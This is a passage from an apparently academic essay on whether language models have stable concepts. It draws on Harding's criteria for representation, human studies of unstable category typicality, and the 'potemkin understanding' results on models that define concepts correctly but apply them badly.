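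Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't require stable behaviour. An honest model and a deceptive one could use the same true belief to give opposite answers. The belief we decode must stay the same under rewording, but that is not enough, because many other properties are as coherent as truth, such as "most Westerners believe this". Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also stay stable over a conversation, so the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found would not automatically disqualify a representation.

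Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, is more permissive about the form a representation can take. Her question is when a model represents a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun. What does the representing, in her account, is the whole pattern of activations that the model computes at some place for all the inputs s of a task D:

h(D) = { h(s) : s in D }

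Her first criterion, information, requires that the activations reduce our uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we see the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's error can't be lower than H(Z | h), so an accurate probe is enough to show that the activations carry information about Z. Harding stresses that a single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, much as you need the code book to read a signal flag.

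The second criterion, use, requires the model to use this information for the task. To test it, a researcher alters an activation so that probes predict Z with less certainty but still give nearly the same predictions about other properties. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the activation, the alteration has to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers.

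The third criterion is that the representation can be wrong. In Harding's example, a model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model can misrepresent a noun. Similarly, a model whose activations change under a second query may still be representing docks, but incorrectly.

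Harding's criteria do not require a concept to be represented by a single vector. A circle or several clusters would also qualify, as long as a plausible decoder exists. The only behavioural requirement is that the representation contribute to good performance on D, so whether rewording matters depends on which questions D contains. A model can meet all three criteria when D uses a single template and still fail under every other template. If D contains twenty templates, one probe has to succeed across all of them.

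In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an older standard, which he called the Generality Constraint. It holds that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. For example, someone who can think that the dock is wet and that the obelisk is old must be able to think that the dock is old. If they can't, they have presumably learned "the dock is wet" as an unstructured whole.

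Evans explained this structure in terms of abilities. Two thoughts about the dock exercise the same ability, and he did not require that an element recur in both, so his constraint doesn't require a stable vector. It also doesn't require the same behaviour under every wording, because it concerns new contents, and rewording doesn't change the content. But the constraint is hard to reconcile with the wording reading, since responses tied to particular strings give us no reason to expect success with new combinations.

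The constraint is hard to apply to a language model. The training data are so large that many combinations that seem new may already occur in them. A model could also handle "the dock is wet" and "the dock is old" through two unrelated mechanisms, and so pass a behavioural test without the common ability that Evans had in mind. Ruling this out would require looking inside the model, for example for attention heads that both thoughts depend on.

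### How stable people's concepts are

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category something is. A dog, for instance, is a better example of an animal than a platypus. The ordering of a category's members from best example to worst is called its graded structure. People seemed to agree closely in their ratings, and most psychologists explained the ratings by a fixed structure in long-term memory. Lawrence Barsalou disputed this in "The Instability of Graded Structure" (1987).

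Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reviews Barsalou's evidence, much of it unpublished, before arguing against his conclusion. Across 20 groups, the average correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.30 to 0.60. When people rated the same items again up to a month later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at about 0.80 for every delay except the shortest, one hour.

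Rosch's figures were higher because they compared the averages of groups. If two people's ratings correlate at r on average, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at about

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.45 and groups of 20, R is 0.94, so the group averages agree almost perfectly even though two individual members may agree rather poorly. Similarly, averaging a concept direction over hundreds of prompts can make it look stable even when the directions from individual prompts agree poorly.

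People vary even more when they have to produce answers. Scott cites studies by Francis Bellezza in which people listed members of a category twice, a week apart. The overlap between a person's two lists was 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the overlap between different people's lists was 0.44. When they listed the properties of things, the overlaps were about 0.50 and 0.20.

Context changes the ratings too. In an experiment by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people read that two secretaries gossiped over a beverage during their morning break. They then rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than people did without the sentence. Barsalou reported that American students judged robins and sparrows to be typical birds when they took an American point of view, but swans and peacocks when they took a Chinese one.

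Barsalou concluded that people construct concepts when they need them, using part of what they know, and he called stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction". In earlier work he had studied ad hoc categories such as things to save from a burning house. Money, children and pets have little in common, yet people readily agree that they are good examples. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, extend the idea to all concepts, categories and word meanings. They suggest that people construct these afresh each time they use them, and that the result depends on how the cue interacts with the physical, social and linguistic context. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, use this proposal to reinterpret experiments on whether the language people speak affects how they think.

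If Casasanto and Lupyan are right, people don't have a picture of a dock that stays the same across queries either. The family reading would then describe how concepts normally work in anything that has them, and a change in a model's pictures would not by itself mean that the model lacks the concept.

The philosopher Edouard Machery raises a different doubt in *Doing without Concepts* (2009), where he argues that what psychologists call a concept is several kinds of knowledge. People may have a summary of what dogs are typically like, memories of particular dogs, and something like a theory of why dogs are as they are. He thinks these have so little in common that psychology should drop the term "concept". Each kind of knowledge could still be quite stable. If a model resembled people in this respect, queries about how docks look might all lead to one picture, and queries about what docks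 are for might all lead to another. It would then be a mistake to ask which picture shows the model's concept of a dock.

#### The case for a stable core

Scott's reply to Barsalou starts with the finding that people rate given items more consistently than they list items of their own. This is what one would expect if rating draws on a fixed structure and listing also depends on mood and whatever comes to mind. People's ratings changed mostly for items of intermediate typicality and changed little for very good and very bad examples. Scott suggests that people use the two ends of the scale consistently and have a lot of room to vary in the middle. People also vary less when they rank the items than when they give each one a number.

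Scott argues that the secretaries' coffee doesn't show that context changed the concept of a beverage. The participants may have been rating examples of a different concept, something like "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning". This is plausible for that sentence, but if every change in the ratings counts as a switch to another concept, no experiment could show that a concept is unstable. The same problem arises for models, since anyone can claim that the query that produced a container port was about a different concept of a dock. To avoid it, researchers would have to decide before they see the pictures which rewordings preserve the meaning.

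Scott also ran an experiment to test whether the usual rating task creates its own context. One group of 32 students rated items on printed lists that showed the other members of the category. Another group of 31 saw one item at a time on a screen, mixed with items from nine other categories. Scott reports that the results support stable concepts. However, one of the two predictions was that the groups would agree, and group averages can agree closely even when individuals do not.

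In *Typicality*, Dieciuc and Folstein (2018) think both sides are right about different things. Structural typicality reflects which features go together in a person's experience, such as beaks and feathers, and is relatively stable in long-term memory. Functional typicality reflects which parts of that knowledge a person uses for a task, and changes with the task. A tree normally has more in common with a bush than with a car, but not for someone looking for something heavy to tie a rope to.

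Dieciuc and Folstein's most striking evidence for a stable structure comes from semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of categories. Patients lose knowledge of atypical members and features first. They may fail to recognize a penguin as a bird but call a butterfly a bird, and they draw camels without humps and ducks with four legs. The pattern appears in sorting, naming and drawing, so very different tasks seem to depend on the same stored structure. Dieciuc and Folstein also cite two studies in which people's typicality judgments hardly changed when they took on another perspective, which conflicts with Barsalou's result for birds.

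This account resembles the single-representation reading, with the task in the role of the query. In a frozen model, the counterpart to long-term memory is the weights, which are the same for every query. But stable weights don't guarantee that any part of the model is organized around docks. The dementia studies suggest a better test, in which a researcher would damage the suspected representation of docks and compare the model's errors under several very different queries. If the model began to confuse docks with piers under all of them, the natural explanation would be that the queries rely on a common structure.

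We can't use the human figures as a pass mark for models, because a correlation of 0.80 between two sets of ratings can't be compared with the similarity of two images. People's ratings also changed when the question stayed the same, but a frozen model's activations don't. The cases on which people vary are more informative. If a model counts a container port as a dock under one wording but not under another, it behaves much like a person who is unsure about an intermediate case. But if rephrasing the question makes it reject an ordinary jetty with boats tied to it, the instability of human concepts doesn't explain the change.

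### Correct definitions and failed applications

Language models do fail on cases that look clear. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they did not.

They use this kind of failure to question how people test models. In their framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0). For the concept of a haiku, the strings include possible definitions as well as poems. There is one correct interpretation, f\*, and a set F_h of all the interpretations that people might have. This set is small because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5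 syllables will get all their haikus wrong in the same way.

A few questions can therefore be enough to test a person. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set S of such questions a keystone if

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*, for every f in F_h

Nobody with a human misunderstanding of the concept could answer all the keystone questions correctly. But a model's misunderstandings may lie outside F_h, in which case it can answer them all correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

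To measure it, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone for each of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined. The reported potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, they doubled that share so that a rate of 1 corresponds to chance.

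| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on classification and from 0.23 to 0.62 on generation. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. But they show that a model can define a concept correctly and still apply it badly.

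It is less clear whether this sets models apart from people, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is convincing for the rhyme, but many students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then fail to recognize it in a table of payoffs, so a definition would be a bad keystone for them too. The bias classification task used Reddit posts labelled by experts, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy. In the literary tasks, a language model may miscount syllables even if it has the concept of a haiku, because it processes fragments of words rather than sounds.

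Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one definition is too weak a keystone. In a simulation, they also required correct answers to some classification questions, then checked whether the model got all ten of a further set right. Adding questions to the keystone improved the results only modestly. But the criterion is demanding, since a model that answered each question correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

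#### Wrong or inconsistent

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues used a text version of a crossing test. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed each model its own output in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. They again doubled the share of disagreements, so that 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance-level consistency.

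The average score was 0.22, which corresponds to disagreement in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03, so high inconsistency was not a general feature of language models even in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent with itself but still got about 24% of the classification questions and 52% of the editing questions wrong. That looks more like a stable misunderstanding, or a lack of skill at editing, than a concept that changes with the query.

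Another procedure started from questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers, because a model that marked everything correct would otherwise look consistent. The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a potemkin rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound, since a model can also mark its own mistakes as correct.

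The potemkin rate from the MMLU procedure is a lower bound on how often something went wrong, but the error may be in the grading rather than the answer. In the paper's illustration, Claude answers that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, but the model then graded it as wrong. The two automatic measures also rank the models quite differently. GPT-4o and Claude had by far the worst consistency scores but two of the three lowest potemkin rates, so the measures probably don't capture a single defect.

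Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. However, their tests involve only text, and the rhyme example fits at least as well with the possibility that GPT-4o had the information it needed but didn't use it when it wrote the poem. When it judged the poem, it could tell that the words didn't rhyme. Similarly, many people can tell a good drawing of a horse from a bad one but can't draw a horse. Opiełka and colleagues found that a model can represent a relation correctly even when its answer is wrong. Researchers would have to examine the activations to learn whether writing and judging use different representations of rhyme.

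Still, someone who excuses a model's instability by comparing it to people assumes that the model fails in the ways people do, and these results undermine that assumption. If a model can define a concept and then fail on a clear example, a few good answers don't justify as much trust in the model as they would in a person.

### Stating the range of queries

One response is to state the queries for which a claim holds instead of asking whether a model has a concept. A researcher might replace "the model has the concept of a dock" with the claim that a linear probe at layer 20 identifies docks in photographs with at least 95% accuracy under each of twelve question templates, and that erasing what the probe detects makes the model's answers worse under all twelve. This claim covers two of Harding's criteria, information and use, and another researcher can check it.

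Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should do about as well on another sample from the same exam. We can infer much more from a person's score, because we know how people misunderstand things. Until we know this about models, we can use their exam scores only to support claims about similar questions. Lee and colleagues restrict claims of linearity in a similar way.

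Stating the range also settles some disputes that are only about wording. If one team finds a stable representation of docks across captions and another finds none across captions and multiple-choice questions, both can be right. Readers can then compare how general representations are, since one that works for fifty templates in three languages is more general than one that works for twelve in English.

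A philosophical objection to this appears in *Representation in large language models* (2025), which argues that building the task into the criteria for representation, as Harding does, makes claims about representation much less general and so weaker as explanations. The paper accepts such criteria for particular applications but not for a general account. If a model answers questions about docks correctly under twelve templates, writes a plausible story set on a dock and recognizes one in a drawing, a single representation would explain all of this. A list of claims about separate ranges of queries would mostly repeat what we had observed.

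It is also hard to specify the range of queries. "All queries about docks" relies on our own concept of a dock to decide which queries belong. A list of exact strings avoids this problem, but a claim about those strings alone doesn't tell users how the model will handle other wordings. Someone who plans to monitor a harbour with a model will phrase queries in ways that no researcher tested, and asks whether the model has the concept of a dock in order to predict how it will respond to them.

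The two kinds of claim can work together if the general one is treated as a hypothesis. Evidence always comes from some range of queries, and the claim that "the model has the concept of a dock" predicts that the model will also succeed on queries outside that range. The best test uses queries as unlike the original ones as possible, such as a description that avoids the word "dock" or a question in another language. The pattern of failures then matters more than whether any occur. If the model fails whenever it has to answer with a letter, the hypothesis still holds, with one exception that probably has nothing to do with docks. But if researchers have to list the failures one wording at a time, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything, and they know only the results they have listed.
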